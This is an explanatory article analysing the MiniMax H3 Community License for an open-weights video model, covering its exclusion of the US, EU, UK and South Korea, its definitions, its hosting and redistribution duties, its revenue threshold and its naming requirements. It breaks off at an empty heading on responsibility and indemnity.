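# The MiniMax H3 license and its exclusion of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

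## What is MiniMax H3, and which terms govern it?

MiniMax H3 is an AI model that makes short videos with sound. MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose shares trade in Hong Kong, announced H3 on July 31, 2026. On August 3 it put the trained model up for download on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. The standard license that came with the download, the MiniMax H3 Community License, grants no rights in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Customers there can still pay to use H3 on MiniMax's own servers or apply for separate permission to run it themselves.

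MiniMax had already built two generations of video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02, and it also develops language models. Reuters' *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth* (2026) put its 2025 revenue at $79 million, up 159% from the year before, with more than 70% of sales outside China. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $116.6 million. MiniMax's developer platform and other services for businesses brought in 63.4% of that, up from 30.3% a year earlier.

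### What the model does

H3 accepts text, images, video and audio in a single request. In its launch post, MiniMax gives the example of a written request to combine the camera movement from one video, a character from a picture and the vocals from an audio file. According to the model card, the technical description MiniMax published with the download, a request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, but no more than 12 files in total. The finished clip lasts 4 to 15 seconds and has stereo sound. Characters can speak, and MiniMax lists 11 languages in which it considers the dialogue stable.

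The launch post names advertising, e-commerce, product design and games as intended uses, so MiniMax was aiming at paying professionals from the start. Early results were good but uneven. *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a test that asked for a 15-second aerial landscape. The mountains and grassland were convincing, but the temple buildings still looked AI-generated.

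On August 3, 2026, H3 ranked first for video editing with audio on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* also reported that it ranked second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video. Developers who could not use the H3 download therefore had no equally strong downloadable alternative for video editing.

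### Weights, self-hosting and hosted access

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. H3's main network has 33 billion weights. People in the field call weights "open" if the developer lets the public download them, whatever conditions the license sets.

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware one owns or rents. MiniMax's sample instructions for H3 assume four graphics processors. But Atlas Cloud, a company that sells hosted access to H3 and other models, puts the smallest working set of files at 42.5 gigabytes, down from 123.6 at full precision. It cites an estimate from ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and video models, that a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory is enough. This is possible through offloading, in which the computer keeps part of the model in its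 ordinary memory and moves it to the card when needed. Clips take longer to generate that way, but a hobbyist with a good gaming computer can make them, so the license's territorial limits matter to individuals as well as studios.

The alternative is a hosted API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The customer pays per clip or per second of video and never receives a copy of the weights.

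Someone who self-hosts the model can keep unreleased footage on their own machine. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own material, for instance so that it draws one character the same way in every scene. An API customer needs no special hardware and gets MiniMax's full system. MiniMax can filter API requests and close accounts, but it can't control use of the weights this way once someone has copied them. In its *Q&A About License*, posted on the model's Hugging Face page, MiniMax cites this difference to explain why it offers the API worldwide but restricts the weights.

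### From the promise to the download

The launch post of July 31 did not include a license. MiniMax wrote that it planned to open the weights "in the coming days, subject to applicable laws and regulations". That last phrase was the only hint of a limit, but it named no country, and companies use such wording so routinely that few readers would have expected MiniMax to exclude whole markets. The post's title called H3 "an open model", and MiniMax said it wanted to support the open-source community and make it easier for users to build customized versions.

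Chinese coverage that day was even less cautious. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026) repeated the promise that the weights would be released within days but omitted the legal proviso. The introduction to 雷峰网's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源* said that a flagship video model was now available to everyone, although nobody outside MiniMax's circle could yet download it or read its terms.

The Community License is dated August 2. MiniMax released the weights on August 3, and 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026) had reported the release by late morning. 财经网's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026) reports that many chip makers and software platforms supported H3 the same day, including Huawei, AMD and Intel. AMD and Intel are from the United States, where the license grants no rights.

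So the public learned of the four-territory exclusion from the license itself, at most a day before the weights arrived. There is no record of whether MiniMax had already decided on the exclusion when it made the promise. One developer complained under the Q&A that the company had promoted open weights heavily without making the restrictions clear beforehand, and the launch post supports that complaint. Even after the release, the exclusion was easy to miss. The Decoder reported the license's revenue limit for commercial use but did not mention its territorial limits.

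### Why open weights are not open source

MiniMax calls the August 3 publication an "open-source release" in its model card, and the Chinese headlines use 开源, the ordinary Chinese term for open source. The release is not open source by the usual standard in software.

The standard is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, maintains. Under the fifth criterion, a license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons. In its commentary, the Initiative addresses the similar case of export restrictions, which some countries place on certain software. An open-source license may remind users to obey these laws, but it may not include the restrictions in its own terms. A license that withholds its rights from everyone in four named territories therefore fails the fifth criterion, even if there are good legal reasons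 for the exclusion.

H3's license would fail even without the list of excluded territories, because companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need separate authorization from MiniMax.

One part of the download is open source. H3 uses Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to read text and images, and MiniMax includes that model's full weights. Alibaba published it under Apache 2.0, a widely used license that grants rights worldwide, so a developer in Texas or Berlin can get it from Alibaba and use it freely. But the developer needs MiniMax's permission to use the network that produces the video, which is MiniMax's own.

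"Open weights" is the more accurate term for H3, and MiniMax uses it in the Q&A. It means that the files are available to download, but doesn't specify who may use them.

### What MiniMax released and what it kept

The complete H3 system has three modules, and the public can download only the middle one.

| Module | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| H3-Context-IR | Interprets the user's request and rewrites it as a detailed, structured description | MiniMax's servers |
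| H3-Base | Generates video and sound from that description, by default with 768 pixels on the shorter side | Anywhere, from downloaded weights |
| H3-Regenerate-2K | Takes the 768-pixel clip and the original request and makes the clip again at 2K resolution | MiniMax's servers |

H3-Context-IR works out how the reference materials relate to each other and to the clip the user wants, and fills in details the user left open. In one of the model card's examples, its output for a ten-second science-fiction scene specifies the camera movement, the captain's uniform, the second at which the shot changes, the hum of the ship and the entry of a French horn. MiniMax calls the module critical to the quality of the result, but says it left the module out of the release because the module depends on several hosted models and services. People who host H3 themselves can write such descriptions with the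 help of MiniMax's published guides, or build their own software to do it.

MiniMax also screens users' submissions and the rewritten prompts for unlawful, pornographic or infringing content. The model card describes this screening as part of the hosted module, so it does not apply when someone writes their own descriptions and feeds them directly to H3-Base.

The 2K module, H3-Regenerate-2K, is different in that MiniMax has promised to release it "once it is ready". It sends the small clip back through the H3 model with the original request, so that it can recover details such as small lettering from the source material. Ordinary upscaling software enlarges a finished picture and has to estimate those details. Advertisers will notice the module's absence most because they need brand names to stay legible.

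H3-Base comes in two versions. One works from text alone or from a first and last frame, and the other works from reference images, clips and sound. Both are distilled. Models of this kind normally make two calculations at each step, one with the user's prompt and one without, and combine them so that the result follows the prompt more closely. Distillation trains the model to produce the combined result in a single calculation, which saves time. MiniMax did not include the undistilled weights in the public download. *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page from Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, lists them in the top tier of a paid license.

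### Two sets of terms

The Community License governs the downloaded weights. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, a clause-by-clause reading from August 5, identifies the licensor as Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. MiniMax (2025) names the same company as its contracting party in its paid subscription terms, so Nanonoble is MiniMax's usual signatory and was not set up for H3.

Under MiniMax's *Terms of Service*, each of the company's services has its own product terms, and a separate set of platform terms covers the hosted API. Atlas Cloud concludes that a customer who has used only the API and never downloaded the weights has not accepted the Community License and has no obligations under it. Atlas Cloud earns money when people choose hosted access, so its advice should be read with some care. However, MiniMax also states in its Q&A that the API is available globally and that the regional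 limits apply to the open weights.

Two situations are more complicated. Some customers use H3 through another company's servers, under a contract with that company. If that company runs the downloaded weights, it needs its own rights under the Community License and, on Atlas Cloud's reading, has to pass some of the license's rules on to its users. The other situation is a workflow that MiniMax recommends for 2K video. The user sends a request to the hosted H3-Context-IR, generates the clip on their own hardware with H3-Base, then uploads it to the hosted H3-Regenerate-2K. The API's terms govern the first and last steps, and the Community License governs the middle one.

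Most users fall under either the platform terms or the Community License. An advertising agency in Chicago that sends its prompts to MiniMax's API is an ordinary customer under the platform terms. If the same agency downloads H3-Base and runs those prompts on its own workstation, it needs rights under the Community License, which grants none in the United States.

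## How does the license define territory, users and deployment?

The Chicago agency cannot run its downloaded copy of H3 in the United States because a short list near the top of the Community License excludes the country. It is less obvious whether the agency could rent a server in Singapore, send an employee to Tokyo to run H3 there, or buy finished clips from a studio in Brazil. The answers depend on how the license defines its territories, the licensed material and "you".

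Quotations from the license are second-hand. Most come from Atlas Cloud's clause-by-clause reading, dated August 5, and the rest from Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights*, which the company checked on August 3. Neither article reproduces the definitions of "you", "MiniMax H3 Works" or "Outputs", so readers have to infer them from the clauses that use the terms.

### The two territories

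Section I.5 defines the Excluded Territories as the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States of America and the Republic of Korea. Shinku, a Hugging Face user, quoted the same definition in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. Section I.3 defines the Applicable Territory as the rest of the world, so the license grants rights everywhere else, including mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, India, Brazil and Canada.

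The license lists the excluded territories by political name and does not define their borders. Norway and Switzerland are outside the European Union, so developers there have rights under the license, even though Norway applies much of EU law through the European Economic Area. Jersey and the Isle of Man are not part of the United Kingdom. Puerto Rico's status is less clear, because it belongs to the United States but people do not always include it when they refer to the country. It is also unclear whether a country that later joined the EU would become an Excluded Territory upon joining.

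Both definitions describe geographic areas, without any test of nationality, residence or company registration. Other clauses have to define what connects a person to one of those areas.

### What the license covers

Section I.6 defines "MiniMax H3" as the video model and its "software and algorithms, including trained model weights", as released on Hugging Face. The territorial limits therefore apply to MiniMax's code as well as the weights, but not to the hosted modules.

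The same license terms apply to Comfy's smaller, repackaged H3 files, which many people will download instead of MiniMax's own. Some versions store the weights at lower precision, and others also leave out part of the network. About 13 billion of the 33 billion weights only produce values that a developer can calculate in advance, so people who only want to make clips don't need them. According to Atlas Cloud, anyone who redistributes H3 must include the license and mark the files they changed.

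The license's main restrictions use the broader term "MiniMax H3 Works" (H3 Works). This term must include H3 itself, and it almost certainly includes Model Derivatives, which are models made from H3. Atlas Cloud writes that a company selling access to a fine-tuned H3 remains subject to the territorial limits, which makes sense only if the restrictions also cover derivatives. Section VI.1 gives developers ownership of the Model Derivatives they make, so a developer in Tokyo can own a fine-tuned version of H3 but still have no right to run it in Seoul.

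Outputs are the clips that H3 generates. Section I.11 separates them from Model Derivatives, so a studio that delivers an advertisement is not delivering a version of the model. But Section V.4, the main territorial prohibition, applies to both Outputs and the H3 Works. It also covers "results", which Atlas Cloud does not define. That term might include a feature film containing three seconds of H3 footage, or it might mean the same as "Outputs".

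Under Section VI.4, MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs". Its restriction on where people may show these clips is therefore a condition that the licensee accepts in return for the weights, not a right based on owning the clips. The condition may not bind someone who receives a clip but never accepted the license.

### Who "you" are

In the license, "you" means the licensee. Section VI.4 makes "you and your users" responsible for Outputs, so "users" here are the people a licensee serves, such as the customers of a video app built on H3. Atlas Cloud reports no separate definition of "users", but it does report that licensees must bind their users to the license's restrictions, including the prohibited uses listed in Exhibit A. An app's customers therefore come under the territorial limit through the app's terms of service, even if they never download H3.

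MiniMax's February license for its M2.5 model gives some idea of how the company usually defines "you." The definition included "your employer or any other person or entity" for whom someone accepts the agreement (MiniMax, 2026). That person also had to be old enough under the applicable law, but the definition did not restrict where the person lives. If MiniMax used similar wording for H3, an employee who downloads the weights for a studio accepts the terms on the studio's behalf. However, MiniMax may have changed the definition when it added territorial limits.

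### What counts as deployment or commercial use

The License Q&A refers throughout to "deploying" H3, but Atlas Cloud reports that the license itself doesn't define deployment. The territorial clause, Section V.4, doesn't need a definition because it applies to anyone who would "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the material in an excluded territory. Self-hosting involves at least two of these acts, since copying the files onto a computer reproduces them and generating a clip uses them. Fine-tuning modifies the model, and uploading the new version distributes it. Showing a finished clip to an audience displays an Output.

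These verbs apply at any scale, from a hobbyist with one gaming computer to a company with a thousand servers. The limit applies even to a person who does not offer H3 to anyone else.

"Commercial use" has no reported definition either. In the license for its M2.7 model, MiniMax defined it as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation" and prohibited it without written authorization. The H3 license has two narrower rules. The first is the $20 million revenue limit, which Atlas Cloud points out counts what the licensee earns from commercial products and services, however little of that comes from H3. The second requires a commercial product that uses H3 to show the model's name in its interface.

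Neither rule affects the territorial limit. A student in Boston who makes clips for fun has no more right to run the weights there than a film studio does. Atlas Cloud reports no exception for research either. One commenter under the Q&A asked whether people in the Excluded Territories needed a formal license, meaning separate permission from MiniMax, "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on another company's website. MiniMax's representative answered only the second question and promised to move the form. Under the wording of Section V.4, researchers in those territories do need a license, because a researcher who posts a clip from Boston displays an Output in the United States.

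### How the license confines its grant

Section II grants the rights to H3. 박 (2026) summarizes the effect in the Korean news report *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*: people in most countries can download H3 and freely use, copy, modify and distribute it under the public license, while people in the four territories must apply for approval. The geographical division is right, but "freely" leaves out the revenue limit and the other conditions.

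The license imposes this division in two ways. First, the grant covers only the Applicable Territory, so someone who downloads H3 in Berlin has no permission from MiniMax to run it there. Second, licensees agree under Section V.4 not to act outside the Applicable Territory. A developer who accepts the license in Tokyo and then runs H3 in Berlin has therefore both exceeded the permission and broken a promise.

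The limit on permission to use the model and the promise largely overlap for the weights, but MiniMax needs the promise to restrict Outputs. Because MiniMax claims no rights in a finished clip, the limit alone would not stop a Tokyo studio from sending one to Berlin.

In Section II, MiniMax also promises to "continuously evaluate the applicable laws" and invites people in the excluded regions to ask for a formal license, which would give them the permission that the Community License does not.

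### Does the place of the act or the person's base decide?

A person's link to an Excluded Territory could depend on where they act, where they live, where their company is registered, or where the server is located. The text favors the place of the act. Section V.4 prohibits certain acts "outside the Applicable Territory", a phrase that describes where someone uses or displays the material. The clause also implies that a person can have rights in one place and lack them in another. For example, it forbids a Japanese licensee from taking H3 to Los Angeles, which a rule based on home country would allow.

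MiniMax describes the limit differently in its public explanations. In one statement, it invites "US-based persons looking to deploy MiniMax-H3" to request a formal license and makes the same offer to "persons based in these regions", meaning the EU, the UK and South Korea. In the Q&A, it refers to "organizations in these regions". Under this wording, where a company is headquartered or a person lives might matter even if the company or person runs the model elsewhere.

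The quoted license text does not restrict use by nationality, although the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 claimed in the headline of its August 3 report on MiniMax that H3 bars Americans (美国人) from using it. An American who lives in Tokyo is not "US-based" in the ordinary sense, and if they run H3 there, they act inside the Applicable Territory.

The table compares the two readings for people who have only the Community License.

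| Situation | If the place of the act decides | If the person's base decides |
|---|---|---|
| A Boston student runs H3 at home | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The same student runs H3 on a laptop during a month in Tokyo and shows the clips only there | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A Tokyo developer runs H3 on a laptop at a trade fair in Los Angeles | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A company registered in Delaware runs H3 at its Singapore office, for customers in Singapore | Allowed | Not allowed if registration determines its base |
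| A studio in São Paulo runs H3 on a rented server in Frankfurt and shows the clips in Brazil | Not allowed | Allowed |
| An agency in Chicago runs H3 on a rented server in Singapore | Unclear for the running itself; not allowed to show the clips in Chicago | Not allowed |

MiniMax's invitation to apply does not necessarily conflict with the license. Most people based in the United States who want to run H3 want to run it there, and they do need a formal license, so MiniMax may have been describing the usual case. It also wrote the Q&A less carefully than a contract. The first question is why the license is "currently limited to the EU, UK, South Korea, and US", which taken literally is the reverse of what the license provides.

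The license is therefore a better guide than the Q&A to what people agreed to. But the Q&A is evidence of how MiniMax understands its own terms, and MiniMax could rely on it in a dispute. An American company that plans to use H3 only in Singapore has the stronger argument under the license's text. It would still be wise for the company to get MiniMax's written confirmation first, because MiniMax has publicly told US-based persons to apply.

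### Servers and websites

A rule based on where people act is harder to apply to remote computing, which can divide a single act between countries. Atlas Cloud concludes that anyone who runs H3 on a processor in Frankfurt produces an unauthorized clip. That reading is sound, since the server holds a copy of the weights and does the calculations in Germany. A server in Singapore may not solve the problem for the Chicago agency, because the person who sends the prompt and receives the clip is still in Chicago, and "use" could refer to what happens in either place. Even if only the server's location counted as the place of use, the agency would display the Output in an Excluded Territory by showing the clip to a client in Chicago.

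The same problem arises when people publish clips online. Atlas Cloud considers it unauthorized to run an advertisement in Berlin, even if it was made lawfully in Singapore. That case is fairly easy because the advertiser chose Berlin. A Japanese artist who posts a clip on a public website may have no particular country in mind, but people in all four Excluded Territories can watch it. Atlas Cloud reports no provision that distinguishes viewers the artist seeks from those who happen to find the page. The artist can post the clip freely from Japan if only the place of uploading counts, but would have to block visitors from the four territories if a clip is on display wherever someone can open it.

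The exclusion also makes it unclear whether developers can share fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, which is in the United States. A user called Shinku asked how the exclusion could work given Hugging Face's location, and closed the discussion after another user linked to the Q&A, but MiniMax does not address hosting there. MiniMax needs no license to publish its own weights, but a developer in Brazil who uploads a fine-tuned H3 to Hugging Face does. If uploading to an American host, or making the files available to American visitors, counts as distribution in the United States, the Community License does not permit it.

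MiniMax could remove much of this uncertainty with a definition of where "use" and "display" take place.

### Changes since August 2

There is no public sign that MiniMax has revised the H3 license since it took effect on August 2, 2026. Atlas Cloud reported the same four excluded territories in both of its August articles and promised to update its clause-by-clause reading if the text changed. In the Q&A, MiniMax committed to announcing license changes "instead of making silent updates".

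According to Atlas Cloud's account of the August text, a small studio in the Applicable Territory needs no commercial license until its revenue passes $20 million. Comfy, which describes itself as the only official reseller of MiniMax's commercial licenses, gives a stricter rule. In a help page updated on September 1, it says that anyone who runs MiniMax models on their own hardware for commercial work, including client work, needs a commercial license. Comfy sells these licenses and may have stated the requirement too broadly. On the same page, it acknowledges that the Community License for MiniMax's Music 3 model allows free commercial use below $20 million in yearly revenue. Without an announced change to the H3 terms, Comfy's summary is weak evidence that the revenue limit has been removed.

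MiniMax later released H3-Image, a model that generates and edits pictures, on November 10. Its community license also limits use to places outside the four territories, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). As with H3, people can download the weights from Hugging Face or pay to use the model through MiniMax's API.

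## What does the license forbid users and deployers to do?

Section V.4 forbids licensees from using, reproducing, modifying, distributing or displaying the H3 Works, their Outputs or "results" outside the Applicable Territory. MiniMax repeats the ban in Exhibit A, the license's list of prohibited uses. Atlas Cloud reports that the ban is the first item on the list, ahead of infringing other people's intellectual property.

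Because the list of prohibited uses repeats the territorial exclusion, a use can count as misuse solely because of where it happens. A licensee who shows a clip in Manchester breaks the first rule on the list, even if the clip is a harmless one of a mountain lake.

### Clips as well as weights

An agency in Singapore can run H3 on its own computers and make a Spanish-language advertisement. Section V.4 covers finished clips, so the agency can show the advertisement in Mexico but not in Spain.

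The limit depends on how someone made the clip. If the same agency makes the advertisement through MiniMax's hosted API, the Community License does not apply and the agency can show it in Madrid. Two clips that look the same can therefore have different legal restrictions, so a studio that uses both the API and the weights needs to record which terms apply to each clip. Atlas Cloud recommends keeping a one-line record for every delivered clip, with the date, model, price and applicable terms.

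Clips from MiniMax's recommended 2K workflow are harder to classify because the downloaded weights produce the clip and the API then reworks it. The API's terms have no territorial limit, but the license's phrase "Outputs or results" is broad enough to include the reworked clip. It is safer to treat it as an Output.

### Forbidden or merely unlicensed

The license does not permit anyone to run H3 in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Only people who accepted the license have also promised, in Section V.4, not to run it there.

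For the weights, the answer is "no" either way. Section V.4 does not use the word "download", but it forbids licensees to reproduce the H3 Works, and downloading a file makes a copy. In MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, the discussion thread that contains the License Q&A, one developer complained that people in the four territories were "legally excluded from downloading, running, modifying, and even using the outputs". That is a fair summary for anyone without a separate license.

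MiniMax claims no rights over Outputs, so a Berlin television station does not need its permission to broadcast a clip. The only obstacle is the promise in Section V.4, which the agency made, not the station. If the agency put the territorial limit into its contract with the station, the station owes the agency a duty to observe it. If the contract omits the limit, the agency has broken the license, but the station probably hasn't.

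Some work on H3 requires no license because it doesn't involve the licensed material. A developer in Ohio can read the model card and write software intended to run H3, as long as the software contains none of MiniMax's code. Testing that software would require a license, because the developer would have to run the model.

### Six cases

The table applies Section V.4 to people who have accepted the Community License and have no other permission.

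| Case | Result | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist in Ohio runs H3 at home | Not allowed | Clear |
| A researcher in Seoul generates sample clips there and posts them | Not allowed | Clear |
| A Singapore firm runs H3 on a rented graphics processor in Frankfurt | Not allowed | Clear |
| A Singapore agency makes an advertisement at home and shows it in Berlin | Making it is allowed; showing it is not | Clear for the agency, arguable for others who handle the advertisement |
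| A US company's Tokyo office runs H3 for customers in Japan | Allowed | Arguable |
| A developer in London trains and publishes a fine-tuned version | Not allowed | Clear |

The license would let the hobbyist generate clips in Toronto but not display them back home in Ohio.

The researcher in Seoul breaks the rule twice, by running the model in South Korea and by posting the clips there. If a colleague in Tokyo generates the clips and sends them to the researcher instead, the colleague breaks the rule by distributing Outputs in South Korea. The researcher may then be free to post them, having never accepted the license.

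The license is less clear about whether the researcher could publish a table of measurements without any video. "Results" might include test scores as well as clips. The word more naturally refers to what the model generates, since it follows "Outputs", but MiniMax could have avoided the ambiguity by leaving the word out.

The Singapore firm can fix its problem by renting a processor in Singapore or Tokyo. It should also make sure its cloud provider will not move the job elsewhere when local machines are busy. If the job moves to Frankfurt or Virginia, the weights move too, and the quoted part of Section V.4 has no exception for a licensee who didn't know.

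In the Berlin case, the outcome is less certain if the agency's client books the advertising slot. The agency has then handed the file to a client in Singapore, which the license allows, and someone else has shown it in Germany. MiniMax could argue that the client is one of the agency's "users", whom the agency had to bind to the territorial limit. The agency could answer that a client who receives a finished film isn't using H3. An agency can avoid this dispute by stating in the contract where the client may show the film.

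#### The Tokyo office

The Tokyo office has the text on its side, though MiniMax's invitation to "US-based persons" to apply for a formal license leaves some doubt.

Ordinary office habits are a bigger risk. If the Tokyo staff email a draft clip to New York for approval, they distribute an Output in the United States. If the company's backup system copies the weights to a server in Virginia, the company reproduces them there. If an engineer in California logs in to the Tokyo machine, it is unclear where the use takes place. The office would need to keep the model and its clips away from the rest of the company.

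#### The London developer

The London developer both modifies and distributes H3 in the United Kingdom. Publishing only a LoRA, a small add-on file that holds the changes to a model instead of a full copy, would not help. *MiniMax-H3-minirun*, the developer nanguoyu's repackaged version of H3 for Macs and iPhones, includes two add-ons that other people released under the permissive Apache 2.0 license: a LoRA that lets H3 make a clip in four steps, and a small program that approximately decodes its video. According to nanguoyu, both are derivatives of the H3 Works, so Apache 2.0 and the Community License both apply and users cannot choose the looser one. That is the safer reading, because an add-on's author can license only their own rights in the file, not MiniMax's.

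### Publishing a modified model from elsewhere

Developers have reached different conclusions about whether someone outside the four territories may publish a modified H3 on a website that anyone can open.

Vflash, a project that develops software for running H3, has reserved a page on Hugging Face but put no model files there because people in the four territories could download them. The project concludes that such a page "needs additional authorization or an authoritative upstream license clarification". Meanwhile, it has published its speed measurements and its own code, which does not include H3's weights.

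Unsloth's *GGUF quantizations of MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3* stores the model's weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines. Hugging Face counted 700,828 downloads of these files in a month. Unsloth includes the license, lists the changes it made and warns that the Applicable Territory excludes some jurisdictions. nanguoyu also supplies the full license and mentions the territorial restriction.

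Vflash's reading fits the word "distribute" better, since a public download page supplies files to people in Chicago as well as Tokyo. But the license also contains detailed rules for passing on copies, and Hugging Face, where MiniMax published H3, is an obvious place to do that. If every upload to a public site broke Section V.4, those rules would be useful only for private transfers and for sites that block visitors from the four territories, which MiniMax may not have intended. The downloads show that developers take the risk, but they aren't evidence that MiniMax permits it.

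The rules for passing on copies are easier to follow. The publisher must supply the license, mark changed files and, under Section III.4, include a notice naming the license and MiniMax's copyright. Unsloth treats lowering the model's precision as a change it must declare, because doing so alters the numbers in the model.

None of these steps gives a recipient in an Excluded Territory any rights. A person in Boston who downloads Unsloth's version receives a copy of a license that does not let them run that version.

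### Serving customers inside the four territories

A company in Toronto might download H3, run it on Canadian servers and sell access through a video app. Its customers would type a description and receive a clip but not the weights. The company would still have duties toward them.

Section III.1 requires the company to give the license to every third party who receives the H3 Works or uses the company's related products, which includes the app's customers. Section V.2 also requires the company to bind these third parties to the restrictions in Section V and Exhibit A. Atlas Cloud concludes that a company would have to rewrite its terms of service before reselling access. A link to MiniMax's license at the bottom of a web page might be enough to give customers the license, but binding them to the restrictions requires terms that they accept.

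According to Atlas Cloud, Section V.5 requires the company to build safeguards against abuse, test them and review them periodically. The company must also provide a way to report problems, and it must suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. Atlas Cloud argues that this work, not the graphics processors, is the real cost of running an H3 service. Atlas Cloud has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative to running one, but the point is plausible for a two-person company, since someone has to read the reports and decide whom to suspend.

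The company still has these duties if it sends customers' requests through MiniMax's hosted prompt module, which includes filters. MiniMax states in its model card that its guardrails "do not affect the Licensee's obligations" under the Community License.

The creator of an uncensored version of another video model, LTX 2.3, asked about making a similar version of H3 and hosting it on a website with "filters for legality". The thread contains no reply from MiniMax. Filters would meet part of Section V.5, but the developer would also need the reporting channel and suspensions that the section requires. Whether MiniMax accepts the content itself depends on the rest of Exhibit A.

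If a customer in Chicago signs up for the Toronto app, the company violates Section V.4 when it sends them the finished clip, because it is distributing an Output in the United States even though its servers are in Canada. When the customer plays the clip, they display it in the United States, which violates the terms that the company had to impose on them.

A startup that runs the public download cannot rely on MiniMax's statement that the API is available worldwide. 박 reports that MiniMax was referring to paid access through its own site or official partners. The startup is not an official partner, so it would need an agreement with MiniMax that covers customers in the United States. A customer there would be wise to ask whether it has one.

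### Is there a duty to block users by location?

Neither of Atlas Cloud's accounts of the license mentions a clause requiring deployers to check IP addresses or block visitors from particular countries. A deployer could therefore argue that its only duty is to tell customers where they may use the service and have them agree to those limits, and that customers are responsible for any breach.

That argument is weak because Section V.4 also applies to the deployer's own acts. The Toronto company distributes the clip itself, whatever its customer has promised. If it accepts an American billing address and sends clips to Chicago every week, it is distributing them to the United States even if its terms of service forbid American use.

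Section V.5 may strengthen the case for blocking. Exhibit A prohibits use outside the Applicable Territory, so a customer who keeps logging in from Berlin could count as a repeat violator whom the company must suspend. But Atlas Cloud describes these requirements as safeguards against abuse, which more naturally suggests fraud or sexual images of real people than an ordinary customer in the wrong country. MiniMax could reasonably defend either reading.

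The license is best read as requiring a result without prescribing the method. The company must not supply clips in the four territories, and the obvious way to comply is to block customers there. It could check both internet and billing addresses, since travelers and people who disguise their location make either one unreliable on its own. Section V.4, as quoted, has no exception for a deployer who took reasonable care, so a company that blocks diligently could still breach it if someone gets through.

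Blocking would not solve the whole problem either. A customer in Toronto can lawfully download a clip, then run it as an advertisement in London. Once the customer has the file, the company has no technical control over it and can only forbid the customer to use it there.

A developer who publishes a modified model has even less control. The Toronto company can close a customer's account, but the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. The developer's only effective choice is where to make the files available, and Vflash and Unsloth differ on this.

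### Revenue above $20 million

The remaining conditions apply everywhere. Under Section IV.1, a licensee whose yearly revenue exceeds $20 million needs "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax". The licensee must request it by email before using H3 commercially.

Accounts differ slightly on what counts as revenue. The Decoder refers to companies "making under $20 million in revenue", which suggests that all income counts. Atlas Cloud says that only revenue from the licensee's commercial products and services counts. The two tests usually give the same result, but a research institute with $50 million in grants and $2 million in sales would exceed the $20 million limit only under the first. Atlas Cloud is the better source because it quotes other parts of the license at length, though it paraphrases this phrase. It reports no rule on whether a small studio must count the revenue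 of a large parent company.

Comfy's stricter rule conflicts with this clause. Comfy had already stated the rule in August, when it wrote in the announcement that it had become the official reseller that running H3 locally for "anything commercial" requires a license. But the $20 million threshold in Section IV.1 would serve no purpose if every business needed a license. Unless MiniMax has changed the license, a small studio in Tokyo can rely on the threshold, although it may want MiniMax to confirm this in writing.

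Comfy's licenses cover a business's own products and content, but not platforms that sell access to H3. A larger version of the Toronto company would therefore have to get a license from MiniMax.

Authorization under Section IV.1 also does not lift the territorial limit by itself. A Japanese broadcaster with $500 million in revenue that wanted to use H3 at home and show the clips in Los Angeles would need to request permission for both.

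### Showing the model's name

Section IV.2 requires a commercial product or service that uses H3 to "prominently display" the name "MiniMax H3" on its user interface. The Toronto company would have to put the name in its app, where customers can see it.

A studio that delivers finished films has no such interface. Atlas Cloud concludes, as its own interpretation, that the studio does not need to put the name in the film. The license's wording supports this, because an advertisement is something H3 made, not a product that uses H3. The case is less certain for a company that uses the model only internally, for instance to prepare storyboards. Its staff use an interface, but the company may not be selling that software.

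An earlier MiniMax license required developers to display "Built with MiniMax AI", but let them do so on a related website, in a blog post or in the product's documentation. The H3 license is stricter, and a line in the documentation is not enough to comply.

Section III.3 also encourages, but does not require, a "Powered by MiniMax H3" credit, a label identifying the video as AI-generated and a technical blog post. A deployer who leaves out the AI label does not break this section, though local law may require one.

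### No use to improve other models

Section V.3 forbids licensees to use H3 or its Outputs "to improve any other artificial intelligence model". Atlas Cloud takes this to rule out distillation, which here means training one's own model to imitate H3. Distillation is the obvious target, since a competitor could otherwise generate a million clips with H3 and train on them.

The wording covers more than competitors. A university training a program to detect fake videos would want examples from a strong model like H3, but the detector is another AI model, as is a system that learns to caption video. Atlas Cloud reports no exception for research or safety work, so on a literal reading both projects need permission, even in a country the license doesn't exclude, such as Japan.

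Fine-tuning H3 itself remains allowed, because the result is a version of H3 and the license expressly gives developers ownership of Model Derivatives. The small decoder in nanguoyu's package is a less clear case. Nanguoyu believes it is a derivative, in which case its author may develop it under the Community License, but if it counts as a separate model, using H3 to improve it would break Section V.3. The answer depends heavily on what "other" means in that section, and Atlas Cloud quotes no definition of it.

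### Responsibility and indemnity

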